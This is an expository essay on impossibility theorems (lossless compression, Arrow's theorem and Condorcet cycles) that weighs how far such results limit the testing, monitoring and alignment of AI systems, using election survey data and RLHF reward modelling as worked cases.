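# When Impossibility Theorems Constrain the Oversight of Real AI Systems

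## What an impossibility theorem says and what it leaves open

An impossibility theorem is a proof that no method of a given kind can meet a set of requirements in every case within a given range. Logic, computer science, economics and statistics each have well-known ones. Some researchers have applied them to artificial intelligence and concluded that it is mathematically impossible to reliably verify advanced AI systems or align them, meaning get them to act as people intend. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, call perfect alignment of AI agents "mathematically unattainable".

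The researchers' claim that perfect alignment is mathematically impossible applies particularly to models general enough to approach human-level or superhuman intelligence. It assumes "universality", roughly that a system can carry out any computation, and "incompleteness", roughly that the system falls under Gödel's theorem, by which any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths without a proof. Conditions like these get lost when the claim is retold. The university's announcement, King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026), opens with the unqualified statement that perfect alignment is mathematically impossible and specifies the level of AI only further down. The paper's own conclusion broadens the subject to foundation models in general (the large models behind today's AI products) and calls attempts to enforce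 uniform alignment on them "futile". Yet in the same researchers' experiment, a series of staged debates on ethical questions, commercial models were hard to argue out of their positions.

The proof and the experiment don't contradict each other, because the proof is about perfection and the experiment is about how particular models answered in ten debates. But anyone who wants to know whether people can oversee AI has to get from a theorem about a mathematical model to a claim about a real system or practice. This step, called the transfer, needs its own argument.

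### The parts of the statement

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that better engineering will not make general AI verifiably safe. The paper's first theorem states that no universal algorithmic procedure can certify the safe behaviour of a highly expressive AGI "infallibly, completely, and tractably". The class of methods is algorithmic procedures, meaning anything a computer could carry out step by step. The requirements are that the procedure never passes an unsafe system, passes every safe one, and finishes in a practical amount of time. The domain, meaning the cases in which a method must work, is every system expressive enough to run arbitrary programs.

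Write M for the class of methods, D for the domain and R for the list of requirements. The theorem then has this form:

> There is no m in M such that, for every x in D, m meets all of R on x.

The theorem means that for each method, at least one requirement fails on at least one case. This alone doesn't settle whether the method fails on a single unusual case or on nearly the whole domain. The failing case can also differ between methods, so there may be no case on which every method fails. The theorem rules out meeting all the requirements together, but a method may still meet some of them. For example, a certifier that rejects every system never passes an unsafe one and finishes immediately. It is useless only because it is incomplete, since it rejects safe systems too.

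The word "every" limits what these theorems rule out. The title *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) would be false if "every" were changed to "any", since a rulebook with one rule that passes one program known to be harmless would refute it. In the abstract of *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) state that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, by Rice's theorem, a classic result about programs, but that engineers can build provably aligned models out of proven parts. Gumbau Mezquita likewise allows that a checker could verify one fixed, finite system at one moment, but argues that no algorithm can extend the certificate to whatever the system turns itself into next.

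### A worked case: compressing files

Lossless compression provides an undisputed example. A lossless compressor, such as gzip, is designed to shorten files so that a decompressor can restore the originals exactly. The theorem is that no lossless compressor shortens every file.

The proof is a count. A file of n bits is a string of n zeros and ones, so there are 2^n such files. Among shorter files there is one of length 0 (the empty file), two of length 1, four of length 2, and so on up to 2^(n−1) of length n−1. The sum is

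> 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−1) = 2^n − 1,

which is one too few. With n = 3, eight files have to fit into seven places. Two of them must end up as the same shorter file, and the decompressor then has no way to tell which original to restore.

Nothing in the argument depends on how the compressor works, so it disposes of clever designs in advance. In 1992 a firm called WEB Technologies advertised a program that would shrink any file over 64 kilobytes to about a sixteenth of its size. The size limit is no escape, as the web essay *Impossibly good compression* explains: take all the files one bit longer than the limit and count again. (The magazine *Byte* tried a test version, and what came out of the decompressor was not what had gone in.)

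People still compress files every day. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) compares a range of compressors on one-gigabyte samples of different kinds of data. Gzip reduced text from the English Wikipedia to 32.3% of its original size but left random data at 100.0%. English text is compressible because some letters, words and phrases are much more common than others. A compressor gives the likely strings short codes, which requires longer codes for the unlikely ones. The theorem applies in full to random data, which has no likely strings, and to well-encrypted data for anyone without the key, because a cipher is designed to hide every regularity.

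We can also measure how much the theorem limits compression. To shrink by at least k bits, a file of n bits must be compressed to one of the 2^(n−k+1) − 1 files of length n−k or less, so fewer than one file in 2^(k−1) can shrink that much. For a saving of just two bytes, that is fewer than one in 32,768. The limit therefore affects almost every file, but it need not make any file much longer. A compressor can use the first bit of its output to mark whether the rest is compressed or copied, so that no file grows by more than one bit.

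The worst case is what can happen on some input in the domain, and the typical case is what happens on the inputs that actually occur. For compressors, the two differ greatly. Even an average over the whole domain would be a poor guide to practice, since nearly all possible files are noise that nobody wants to store. But a result for typical inputs may not hold when the inputs change, and it takes no theorem to show this. Delétang and colleagues also trained a small model on Wikipedia text alone and used it as a compressor. It reduced a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 17.0% of its original size but expanded image data to 215.8%.

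The mathematical model of compression also contains idealizations, which are assumptions that are false or only roughly true of the real system. It treats all strings of n bits equally, as things a user might want to compress. Real archives don't fit this assumption, which is why compressors are useful. The model also assumes that the decompressor receives only the compressed bits. In practice, a computer also stores a file's name and length, and someone could hide data in the name. But the name takes bits to store too, and once those are counted, the result is the same. A critic therefore has to show that correcting a false assumption changes the result, not just that the assumption is false.

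The counting argument also depends on the word "exactly". Most digital photographs and music use lossy formats, from which the decompressor restores something close to the original. If close is good enough, two originals can share one short file, and the counting argument no longer applies. Lossy compression now works for prose too. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) describes how a language model can reword a text while keeping most of its content. In theorems about AI, the counterpart of "exactly" is usually a requirement of certainty or of no errors at all.

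### Language models and the people who oversee them

Language models are also very good lossless compressors. A language model is a program that takes a text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A compressor can turn those probabilities into codes. A text to which the model gives probability p takes up about −log₂ p bits, so better predictions produce shorter files. Developers train the model by adjusting its parameters, often many billions of numbers, until it gives high probability to an enormous body of existing text. Delétang and colleagues point out that this is the same objective as compressing that text. Llama 2, a model from Meta, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its original size, though the model itself takes up many times more space than that gigabyte.

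The program writes by picking a next token according to the probabilities, adding it to the text and starting again. Further training, much of it on people's judgements of sample answers, turns this predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. The assistant becomes an agent when it is connected to tools that let it run code or send messages. Nobody wrote the billions of numbers by hand, so no design document explains what the model will do. Its domain is very large because a user can type anything.

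In AI oversight, people or institutions test, certify, audit, monitor and correct AI systems. Before a release, developers and outside institutes test a model by giving it questions and tasks and grading the results. Certifying a system means vouching that it has some property. The strictest form of certification requires a mathematical proof about the program, but far more often someone signs off after reviewing evidence. Auditors examine a system from outside, sometimes years after it went into use, for instance to compare its errors for different groups of people.

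Monitoring happens while the system runs. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes filters that inspect users' prompts and the model's outputs and actions. Some monitors check an action before the system carries it out, while others review it afterwards. Automated monitors can also pass suspicious cases to a person, which catches more but is hard to do at scale. When developers find a problem, they retrain the model, restrict it or withdraw it.

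Großmann examines verification, monitoring and training and concludes that alignment is "not solvable", where the goal is a guarantee across open-ended conditions of use. Großmann concedes that the theorems about verification are worst-case results and do not show that every restricted system, or every property, is hard to verify. That is a much more modest claim than the title suggests, and it changes little about the everyday work of testers and auditors until someone shows that this work depends on the guarantee.

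### Kinds of impossibility

The theorems cited against AI oversight work in different ways. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) collected more than forty results and sorted them by mechanism into five kinds: deduction, intractability, induction, indistinguishability and tradeoffs. They attribute nearly all of them to a "capacity disparity", an attempt to make a smaller set stand in for a larger one. The compression theorem is an especially clear example.

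Deductive impossibility results concern the limits of proof and computation. They include Gödel's theorem, Rice's theorem and Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. According to the survey, such results rule out a 100% guarantee. Intractability is a more practical limit, where a correct procedure exists but would take more time or memory than anybody has.

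Induction is about learning from limited experience, where too many explanations fit the same data. The best-known examples are the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that all learning algorithms perform equally well if every possible problem is equally likely. As with the random file, that assumption does not describe real problems, and Brcic and Yampolskiy note that some algorithms do beat others once the problems have structure. Indistinguishability is a stricter limit, because if two different inner states produce the same observations, more data will not separate them. The survey's example is that an agent's behaviour does not by itself reveal what the agent wants and how it plans, even to an observer who prefers the simplest explanation.

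In a tradeoff, each requirement can be met alone, but not all of them can be met together. Arrow's theorem on voting and the theorems on fairness between groups are examples. In a more recent one, *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Conitzer and colleagues (2026) model an AI that gives public advice to both a defender and an attacker, and prove a basic tradeoff between helping the defender and keeping the advice public.

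Brcic and Yampolskiy also recorded how well established each result is, and found that some are too specific or rest on implicit assumptions that limit their use. Their survey marks Yampolskiy's own thesis, that humanity cannot stay safely in control of a superior intelligence, as proven only "under degenerate conditions". The proof rules out explicit control, in which the machine takes every order literally. It equally rules out a person's explicit control over other people or themselves, as Brcic and Yampolskiy observe, but people still manage to run hospitals and airlines under that limit.

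The worst case still matters when someone is looking for an input that makes a system fail, because they may produce it deliberately. For example, a sender can defeat a compressor just by sending noise. This is a good reason for the survey to treat safety as a search for worst-case guarantees against an ideal adversary.

Applying a theorem to a practice therefore raises three questions. The first is whether the real system meets the theorem's assumptions, or comes close enough for the proof to go through. The second is whether the practice needs what the theorem rules out. Brcic and Yampolskiy ask this about forecasting what an AI will do ("short of perfection, how much predictability is sufficient?"), and the same question applies to certainty, fairness and truthfulness. The third is how large any unavoidable failure is. It might add one bit to a file, for example, or double the file's size.

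## Arrow's theorem and the dispute over real elections

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow published an impossibility theorem about ways of combining many people's rankings into one. It generalizes a problem that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Political scientists have argued for more than half a century about whether the theorem matters in practice.

Suppose that three voters rank three options:

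| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A | B | C |
| Voter 2 | B | C | A |
| Voter 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each voter has a coherent ranking, but the majority preferences form a loop, called a Condorcet cycle. No option beats every other option in a one-on-one majority vote, so there is no Condorcet winner.

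A cycle gives a lot of power to whoever sets the agenda. If the chair of a committee puts A against B first, A wins and then loses to C. If the chair starts with B against C, B wins and then loses to A. If the chair starts with A against C, C wins and then loses to B. The chair can make any of the three options win by holding it back until the last vote.

### Arrow's requirements

Condorcet and the writers who followed him took particular voting methods and studied their properties. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains, Arrow went the other way: he wrote down the properties first and asked which methods have them. A method here is anything that takes in every voter's ranking and returns one collective ranking. Arrow's requirements, in their modern form, are these:

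- *Unrestricted domain.* The method returns a result for every combination of rankings that the voters could have.
- *Transitive result.* The result is a proper ranking, possibly with ties. If A is at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A is at least as high as C.
- *Pareto.* If every voter prefers A to B, the collective ranking has A above B.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* The collective order of A and B depends only on how each voter orders A and B.
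- *Non-dictatorship.* There is no voter whose every strict preference becomes the collective one, whatever the other voters want.

Arrow proved that no method meets all five conditions when there are at least three options and at least two voters. The method must handle every combination of rankings the voters could submit, and this domain is large even in small cases. Three options allow 13 rankings, including ties, so three voters can produce 13³, or 2,197, combinations.

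Common voting methods violate different requirements. Pairwise majority voting meets all of them except transitivity, as the cycle shows. The Borda count violates independence. With three options, it gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. Suppose three voters rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. B wins with seven points to A's six and C's two. If the two minority voters then move C to last place, their ranking becomes B, A, C, and A wins by eight points to seven, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

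Independence has attracted the most criticism of the five conditions. The political theorist Gerry Mackie argues that it conflates two meanings of "irrelevant". In the 2000 US presidential election, voters' opinions of Abraham Lincoln were irrelevant to whether they preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush. Their opinions of Ralph Nader could be relevant because he was on the ballot, but the condition forbids a method to use those opinions too. Rankings also omit how strongly people feel, and the theorem does not apply to some methods that collect scores or grades instead.

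Non-dictatorship is easier to defend, though people do misread it. A dictator in Arrow's sense gets their way for every possible combination of rankings, including those in which everyone else disagrees. Uhlmann (2023), in *Is Arrow's Dictator a Drinker?*, argues that the dictator may just be a voter who happens to agree with the result, in which case the theorem poses no threat to fairness. This would be a good objection if Arrow's condition were about a single election, but winning once, or even every time so far, doesn't make a voter a dictator.

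### Why the requirements conflict

The standard proof tracks groups of voters who can impose their view. A group is decisive for A over B if the collective ranking has A above B whenever everyone in the group prefers A, whatever the other voters think. By the Pareto requirement, the whole electorate is decisive for every pair. The proof shrinks this group until one voter is left. (To keep it short, assume that no voter's ranking has ties.)

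The proof starts by showing that a group that can decide one pair of options can decide every pair. Suppose a group G gets its way on A over B when everyone outside G prefers B to A. Now suppose everyone in G ranks A first, B second and C third, while everyone outside G ranks B first and orders A and C as they please. The collective ranking puts A above B because G gets its way, and B above C because everyone agrees on that. By transitivity, it puts A above C. By independence, the collective ranking of A and C doesn't depend on where voters put B, so G is decisive for A over C.

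The same argument shows that G is decisive for C over B. Let G rank C first, then A, then B, and let everyone else rank A last. The result has C above A by unanimity and A above B because G is decisive for A over B, so C is above B. Repeating these two steps shows that G is decisive for every pair.

Next, take any decisive group with at least two members and split it into two parts, G1 and G2. Give the voters these rankings:

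| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | A | B | C |
| G2 | C | A | B |
| Everyone else | B | C | A |

Everyone in G1 and G2 prefers A to B, so the result ranks A above B. If it also ranks A above C, G1 has got its way against all other voters, since only G1 prefers A to C. Otherwise, C is at least level with A and therefore above B, so G2 has got its way against all other voters, since only G2 prefers C to B. Either way, one of the two parts gets its way on one pair against all other voters, and we have just seen that such a group is decisive for every pair.

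We can now split the smaller group the same way, and keep going. Because the number of voters is finite, the process ends with a single decisive voter, who is a dictator.

Like the count of short files for compression, this argument does not depend on how the method works, so a cleverer method won't help. But the proof would fail at this step if the domain excluded rankings like those in the last table, which are Condorcet's cycle again with groups in place of single voters.

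### Preferences along a line

Voters' rankings are often restricted in some way. Duncan Black, an economist, identified the best-known restriction in 1948. Voters have single-peaked preferences if we can arrange the options along one line so that each voter has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. Voters only have to agree on the line, such as left to right or cheap to expensive, and can disagree completely about which point on it is best.

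The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which majority voting produces a consistent ranking. Three bears share a pot of porridge. Papa's order of preference is hot, warm, cold; Mama's is cold, warm, hot; and Baby's is warm, hot, cold. Warm beats both hot and cold by two to one, and hot beats cold by the same margin, so the majority ranking is warm, hot, cold.

Black proved that when preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, majority voting always produces a Condorcet winner and never a cycle. If the voters are lined up by their favourite points, the one in the middle is the median voter. The median voter prefers their own favourite to any option on its left, and so does every voter further right in the line, which makes a majority. The same holds for options on the other side, so the median voter's favourite is a Condorcet winner. Preferences over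 any three options are still single-peaked if we ignore the rest, so one of the three must beat the other two, and there can be no cycle. Majority voting therefore meets all of Arrow's other requirements on this restricted domain.

With three options on a line, preferences are single-peaked exactly when nobody ranks the middle option last. In Condorcet's cycle, each option is last for one voter, so the preferences aren't single-peaked however we arrange the options.

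Approximate single-peakedness does not guarantee that majority voting avoids cycles. Suppose that 49% of voters rank Left, Centre, Right, another 49% rank Centre, Right, Left, and 2% rank Right, Left, Centre. Only the 2% violate single-peakedness, by ranking Centre last. Yet Left beats Centre by 51 to 49, Centre beats Right by 98 to 2, and Right beats Left by 51 to 49, which is a cycle.

But a few voters who put the centre last can produce a cycle only when the electorate is already almost evenly divided. If more than half of the voters ranked Left, Centre, Right, then Left would beat Right and there would be no cycle. If fewer than 48% did, Left could not beat Centre even with the help of the 2%. In general, a cycle in this direction requires the share of voters with that ranking to fall in a band just below one half, and the band is only as wide as the share of voters who put the centre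 last.

### Riker and his critics

William Riker's book *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) is the most influential application of Arrow's theorem to real politics. It argues against the idea that democratic decisions express the will of the people. Mackie (2009), in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory*, divides Riker's argument into several claims. Majorities may cycle, and where they do, whoever controls the agenda can steer the outcome. Voters may vote strategically and so hide what they want. Different voting rules may pick different winners from the same preferences. Riker concludes that nobody can work out what the voters wanted from the result of a vote. He still thinks elections are worth having because they let voters throw out officials, but he holds that it makes no sense to ask whether the voters were right to do so, or what "the people" meant by it.

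Mackie, who rejects this reading, says it became nearly orthodox in American political science. Riker also gave historical examples of supposed cycles, so the argument went beyond what could happen in principle.

One reply predates the book. In *The General Irrelevance of the General Impossibility Theorem* (1967), the economist Gordon Tullock accepted the mathematics but argued that the unavoidable failure is tiny. With many voters spread over a range of issues, he argued, cycles would occur only among options close to the centre of opinion, and these would differ so little that hardly anyone would bother to force another vote.

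Mackie's *Democracy Defended* (2003) disputed Riker's historical cases and nearly every other published claim to have found a cycle. In *Behavioral Social Choice* (2006), Michel Regenwetter and colleagues examined data on actual voters' preferences. They found that perfectly single-peaked electorates never occur, as Ingham notes in *Why Arrow's Theorem Matters for Political Theory* (2018). Mackie nonetheless cites their work, along with *Democracy Defended*, for the conclusion that cycles among mass electorates are absent or trivial.

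Theorists expected cycles to be common because much of the early theory assumed what economists call an impartial culture, in which every ranking is equally likely. In a large electorate of this kind, there is no Condorcet winner about 9% of the time with three candidates, and nearly a third of the time with six. Treating all rankings as equally likely is as unrealistic as treating all files as equally likely in compression. Mackie points out that people who live in the same world will have preferences that are correlated to some degree.

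The assumption also exaggerates how often cycles occur. In an impartial culture every contest between two candidates is a tie on average, so chance decides each one and sometimes produces a cycle. If opinion leans even slightly towards one candidate in each pair, the lean grows in proportion to the number of voters, while the random fluctuation grows only with its square root, so in an electorate of millions the lean outweighs chance. Mackie concludes that the slightest departure from an impartial culture makes cycles less likely as the electorate grows. This is a little too strong, because the leans could themselves form a cycle, which a larger electorate would make more certain. (Smoothed analysis, discussed later, makes this kind of reasoning precise.) We therefore need data to find out how often cycles occur.

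### Counting cycles in 253 elections

Ordinary election results can't be used to measure how often Condorcet's paradox occurs, because most ballots record only a first choice. In *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, Barbaro and Kurella (2025) instead used surveys from the Comparative Study of Electoral Systems, a research programme that questions a representative sample of voters after national elections. The surveys ask voters to rate up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like. Barbaro and Kurella turned each person's ratings into a ranking, for 424,413 respondents across 253 elections in 59 countries between 1996 and 2021. They treated equal ratings as ties, and if a person had rated only one of two parties, they assumed that the person preferred that one.

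They then compared every pair of contenders head to head. None of the 212 parliamentary elections had a cycle at the top, and one of the 41 presidential elections did, Peru's in 2011.

A survey sample might miss a cycle that exists in the electorate, or show one that doesn't. To allow for this, Barbaro and Kurella resampled each election 10,000 times, drawing respondents at random, with repeats, to form a new sample of the original size. In 198 of the parliamentary elections and 34 of the presidential ones, no resample had a cycle. Among the parliamentary elections, the highest shares of resamples with a cycle were about 18% for Peru in 2011 and 11% for Iceland in 2003. They also added random noise to the ratings, up to about a tenth of the scale in either direction, and got similar results. But in Iceland, where many respondents had rated parties equally, the noise broke the ties and the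 share with a cycle fell to 2%.

The Peruvian presidential cycle is doubtful, because 73.9% of the resamples had no cycle. Only some of the surveys come with weights, which correct for kinds of voters that the sample under-represents. When Barbaro and Kurella applied them to Peru, the cycle disappeared from all 10,000 resamples, and Alejandro Toledo, who had finished fourth in the real election, was the Condorcet winner in 96.7% of them. In Croatia's 2007 election, however, weighting raised the share of resamples with a cycle to 11.4%.

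The rarity extends below first place. Among some 8,000 sets of three parties or candidates, Barbaro and Kurella found five cycles.

Their explanation is a loose form of Black's. They regressed respondents' ratings on the distance between the respondent and each party on a left–right scale, and distance alone accounted for about half of the variation. Parties in the middle were less likely to come last. But voters do not simply line up from left to right, since the ratings had three underlying dimensions in 49% of the elections and two in another 34%. Single-peakedness is thus an idealization that is false of nearly every electorate in the data, but the conclusion people draw from it, that majorities don't cycle, holds for almost all of them.

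The 2017 Dutch election shows how a close three-way contest can still be unlikely to produce a cycle. It was the closest such contest in the study, with 938 respondents. D66, a centrist party, beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327 and the left-wing GroenLinks by a margin of 35. The VVD beat GroenLinks by 376 to 368. One way to produce a cycle would be to reverse the two closest results, so that GroenLinks beat the VVD and the VVD beat D66. But only voters who rank GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 last help to reverse both, and there were just 50 of them. Other voters who help to reverse one result either have no effect on the other or reinforce it. For example, a voter who ranks the VVD first helps it against D66 but also helps it keep its lead over GroenLinks.

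This evidence covers preferences between national parties and presidential candidates. It does not cover rivals within an electoral district, or bills and amendments in a parliament, where an agenda-setter has the most scope to influence the outcome. Mackie maintains that nobody has demonstrated cycles in actual legislatures either, but he bases this on rereading disputed historical cases, not on a count like this one. Cycles can also be found with enough searching. Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard reported a real one in *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting* (2001), from a poll on whom Danish voters wanted as prime minister. Barbaro and Kurella count two earlier studies that probably found cycles in national elections, for Denmark in 1994 and the United States in 2016.

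### Why other researchers rarely find a Condorcet winner

Until recently, the literature was much less conclusive. Barbaro and Kurella cite a 2014 survey in which Adrian Van Deemen called the practical importance of the paradox far from settled, largely because reliable data were lacking. Their own study supplies much of the missing data.

A more puzzling disagreement is over how often the same surveys show a Condorcet winner. Desai and Kalandrakis (2022), in *The Core of the Party System*, tested 1,176 parties in 196 surveys from the Comparative Study of Electoral Systems. In 113 of the surveys, they could reject the hypothesis that any party was a Condorcet winner. The published version (2024), which uses stricter statistical controls, puts the share of surveys with a Condorcet winner at 13.8%, and at 42.3% at most. Barbaro and Kurella, by contrast, almost always find one.

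The results differ because the two definitions treat indifferent people differently. For Barbaro and Kurella, D66 beats the VVD if more people prefer D66 than prefer the VVD. Desai and Kalandrakis require at least half of all respondents to strictly prefer the winner, so everyone who rates the two parties equally counts against it. In the Dutch example, 342 people preferred D66, 327 preferred the VVD, and 269 rated them equally. D66 therefore wins on the first definition but not on the second, because only 36% of respondents strictly preferred it.

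Ties are very common in these surveys because many people give the same low score to all the parties they dislike. Desai and Kalandrakis acknowledge that some respondents who report a tie may really have a preference, in which case the test will reject genuine Condorcet winners.

The absence of a winner in their sense therefore doesn't indicate a cycle. They also looked for undefeated parties, meaning parties to which no majority of all respondents prefers any rival, and found at least one in every survey. This is weak evidence against cycles, because a party is easily undefeated when a defeat requires a majority of all respondents. On average, almost three parties per survey were undefeated. If a third of voters were indifferent between each pair, three parties could beat one another in a cycle by small margins and all three would still count as undefeated. Barbaro and Kurella's count is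 the one to use for the frequency of cycles. It also matches what would happen in a real vote between two parties, where people with no preference can stay at home.

### Ingham's reply

All of this assumes that the frequency of cycles matters, but the political theorist Sean Ingham argues that it does not matter for one important use of the theorem.

Ingham starts by separating Arrow's theorem from its applications. The theorem is a statement about functions and relations, not voters. It becomes a claim about voting if the functions represent voting rules, and a claim about the will of the people if they represent definitions of that phrase. Whether an unrestricted domain is a reasonable assumption depends on which interpretation we use.

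Ingham attributes to populists the principle that an election result is legitimate only if there is no other available result that the people would prefer. Suppose that "the people prefer A to B" means that a majority does. Imagine an election with honest candidates, well-informed voters, no fraud and a fair count, in which the majorities form a cycle. Whoever wins, a majority prefers somebody else. The principle then implies that no possible outcome is legitimate, although nobody has done anything wrong. Ingham takes this to be absurd and concludes that the principle is false.

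Such elections matter even if they hardly ever happen, because a principle about what makes outcomes legitimate is meant to hold across possible circumstances, and philosophers routinely test principles on far-fetched cases. Ingham thinks it would be ad hoc for a populist to restrict the principle to electorates without cycles. In any large electorate, somebody holds each of the rankings that make up a cycle, so enough discussion could produce a cycle by changing how many people hold each one. It would be odd if the principle stopped applying because citizens had talked and changed their minds.

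Requiring a larger majority does not rule out cycles either. Suppose the electorate counts as preferring one option to another only when at least three quarters of voters do. If four equal groups rank four options ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, then three quarters of voters prefer A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A. In general, if the threshold is q voters out of n, where q is less than n, a cycle is possible once there are at least 1/(1 − q/n) options.

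Ingham admits that some definitions escape the argument. If the will of the people is whatever comes top in a Borda count, there is always a best option (or a tie for best). The argument then has to rely on independence. Under the Borda definition, "the people prefer A to B" can become false because some voters changed their minds about C, and Ingham doubts that this is what people ordinarily mean by the phrase. This part of the argument is weaker, since it won't persuade anyone who accepts Mackie's point about Nader.

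Ingham is right that rarity is beside the point when the theorem is used against a principle meant to cover every possible electorate. One possible counterexample refutes such a principle, even if 253 elections contain no robust cycle. When the theorem is used to predict trouble, such as unstable majorities or manipulated agendas, the trouble matters only as much as it is likely, which Ingham grants. Riker used the theorem for both purposes. Barbaro and Kurella's data greatly weaken the prediction, at least for national elections, but don't affect the argument against the principle.

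The populist may lose fairly little, however. A populist could amend the principle to say that if there is a Condorcet winner, only that outcome is legitimate, and if there is none, any outcome of a fair procedure is. The amended principle gives a definite answer in Ingham's imaginary election, and it agrees with the original wherever there is a Condorcet winner, which on Barbaro and Kurella's figures is nearly always. It does concede much of what Ingham wanted to establish, that legitimacy sometimes comes from the procedure and not from any popular will. But a populist who accepts the amendment can still criticize actual election results in the same terms as before.

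An election law has to specify what happens for every possible set of ballots, including sets that may never occur. In *The Debates Surrounding Social Choice*, John Patty and Elizabeth Maggie Penn therefore treat unrestricted domain as a technical condition that any well-defined rule satisfies, not as a claim that voters might have any preferences at all. A rule for breaking cycles, like a rule for breaking ties, is worth having even if it is rarely used.

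### Burlington and Alaska

People often bring up Arrow's theorem when an election produces a strange result. Two American examples show why this can be a mistake.

In 2009, Burlington, Vermont, elected its mayor by instant-runoff voting. Voters rank the candidates, and officials repeatedly eliminate whoever has the fewest first choices and transfer those ballots to each voter's next choice, until somebody has a majority. Kurt Wright, a Republican, led on first choices with 33%, followed by Bob Kiss, a Progressive, with 29% and Andy Montroll, a Democrat, with 23%. Montroll was eliminated in third place, and Kiss then beat Wright. But the ballots show that Montroll would have beaten Kiss head-to-head with about 54% and Wright with about 56%, which made him the Condorcet winner.

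Much the same thing happened in August 2022, when Alaska used the method to fill a vacant seat in the US House of Representatives. Mary Peltola, a Democrat, faced two Republicans, Sarah Palin and Nick Begich. Begich had the fewest first choices and was eliminated, and Peltola then beat Palin. The ballots show that voters preferred Begich to Peltola by about 53% to 47%, and to Palin by about 61% to 39%.

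Each election had a spoiler, meaning a losing candidate whose presence changes who wins. Had Wright not run in Burlington, Montroll would have beaten Kiss. Had Palin not run in Alaska, Begich would have beaten Peltola. Both results violate independence. Arrow's theorem implies that every ranked method must break one of the requirements somewhere, but it did not force these violations, because majority preferences produced a consistent ranking in both Burlington (Montroll, Kiss, Wright) and Alaska (Begich, Peltola, Palin). Any rule that elects the Condorcet winner when there is one would have avoided both failures. They happened because instant-runoff voting eliminates a candidate for having few first choices, even if most voters prefer that candidate to each of the others.

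This kind of failure seems to be far more common than cycles. The Condorcet winner came first in the vote in only 79% of the presidential elections Barbaro and Kurella studied. They single out Mexico in 2000, where Vicente Fox won although surveyed voters preferred every rival to him. The Condorcet winner finished third. Individual cases call for some caution. The *Electronic supplementary material to 'On the Prevalence of Condorcet's Paradox'* (2025) lists Pedro Castillo as the Condorcet winner for Peru in 2016, but he first ran for president in 2021, so at least one of the names is wrong. Mislabelled names could change the 79% figure, though not the count of cycles.

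A reformer can therefore prevent another Burlington without escaping Arrow's theorem, for example by electing the Condorcet winner and adding a fallback rule for cycles. The University of Chicago's Center for Effective Government expects that the fallback would rarely be needed, because virtually all real elections have a Condorcet winner. The main uncertainty is that this evidence comes from elections held under other rules. Barbaro and Kurella assume that their respondents rated the parties sincerely, and warn that changes to electoral rules may lead people to vote strategically, which could create cycles in the ballots.

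## Combining many people's feedback to train a language model

Training one language model on many people's judgements raises a version of Arrow's problem. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called raters compare responses to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learns from the comparisons to give each response a single score, and the developer then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. The comparisons are in effect votes, which the reward model combines into a collective ranking. Several researchers have therefore used results about voting to argue that RLHF cannot align a model with everybody's preferences, or even with a majority's.

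### From comparisons to scores

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, quote a published account of one such procedure, in which each rater ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt. This yields between 6 and 36 comparisons. The reward model turns them into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, then

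> P(a rater prefers A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

The predicted split among raters depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores predict an even split, a lead of 1 for A predicts that 73% of raters prefer A, and a lead of 2 predicts 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed comparisons as probable as possible.

Siththaranjan and colleagues showed in 2024 that if raters compare every pair of responses equally often, this procedure ranks the responses by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by their total share of wins against all rivals. When a response wins more comparisons than its score predicts, raising the score improves the fit, and when it wins fewer, lowering the score does. At the best fit, each response's predicted share of wins, summed over all its rivals, therefore equals its actual share. A response with a higher score has a higher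 predicted total, so ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by total share of wins.

The reward model therefore has the same faults as the Borda count. If the five voters in the earlier Borda example were raters, the reward model would score B highest, although three of the five put A first. As in Burlington, the majorities are consistent, so a different rule would avoid the failure.

### Two early responses to the voting theorems

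*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) treats raters as voters and concludes from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule can align AI systems democratically. In Mishra's example, 30% of raters rank three responses in the order 1, 2, 3, another 45% rank them 2, 3, 1, and the other 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. Response 2 has the most first choices, but if we eliminate response 3 and transfer its votes, response 1 wins with 55%. The preferences also form a Condorcet cycle, so this is a hard case. But Mishra has no data on how often raters disagree in this way, and a rule that breaks one of Arrow's conditions in some cases may still be acceptable.

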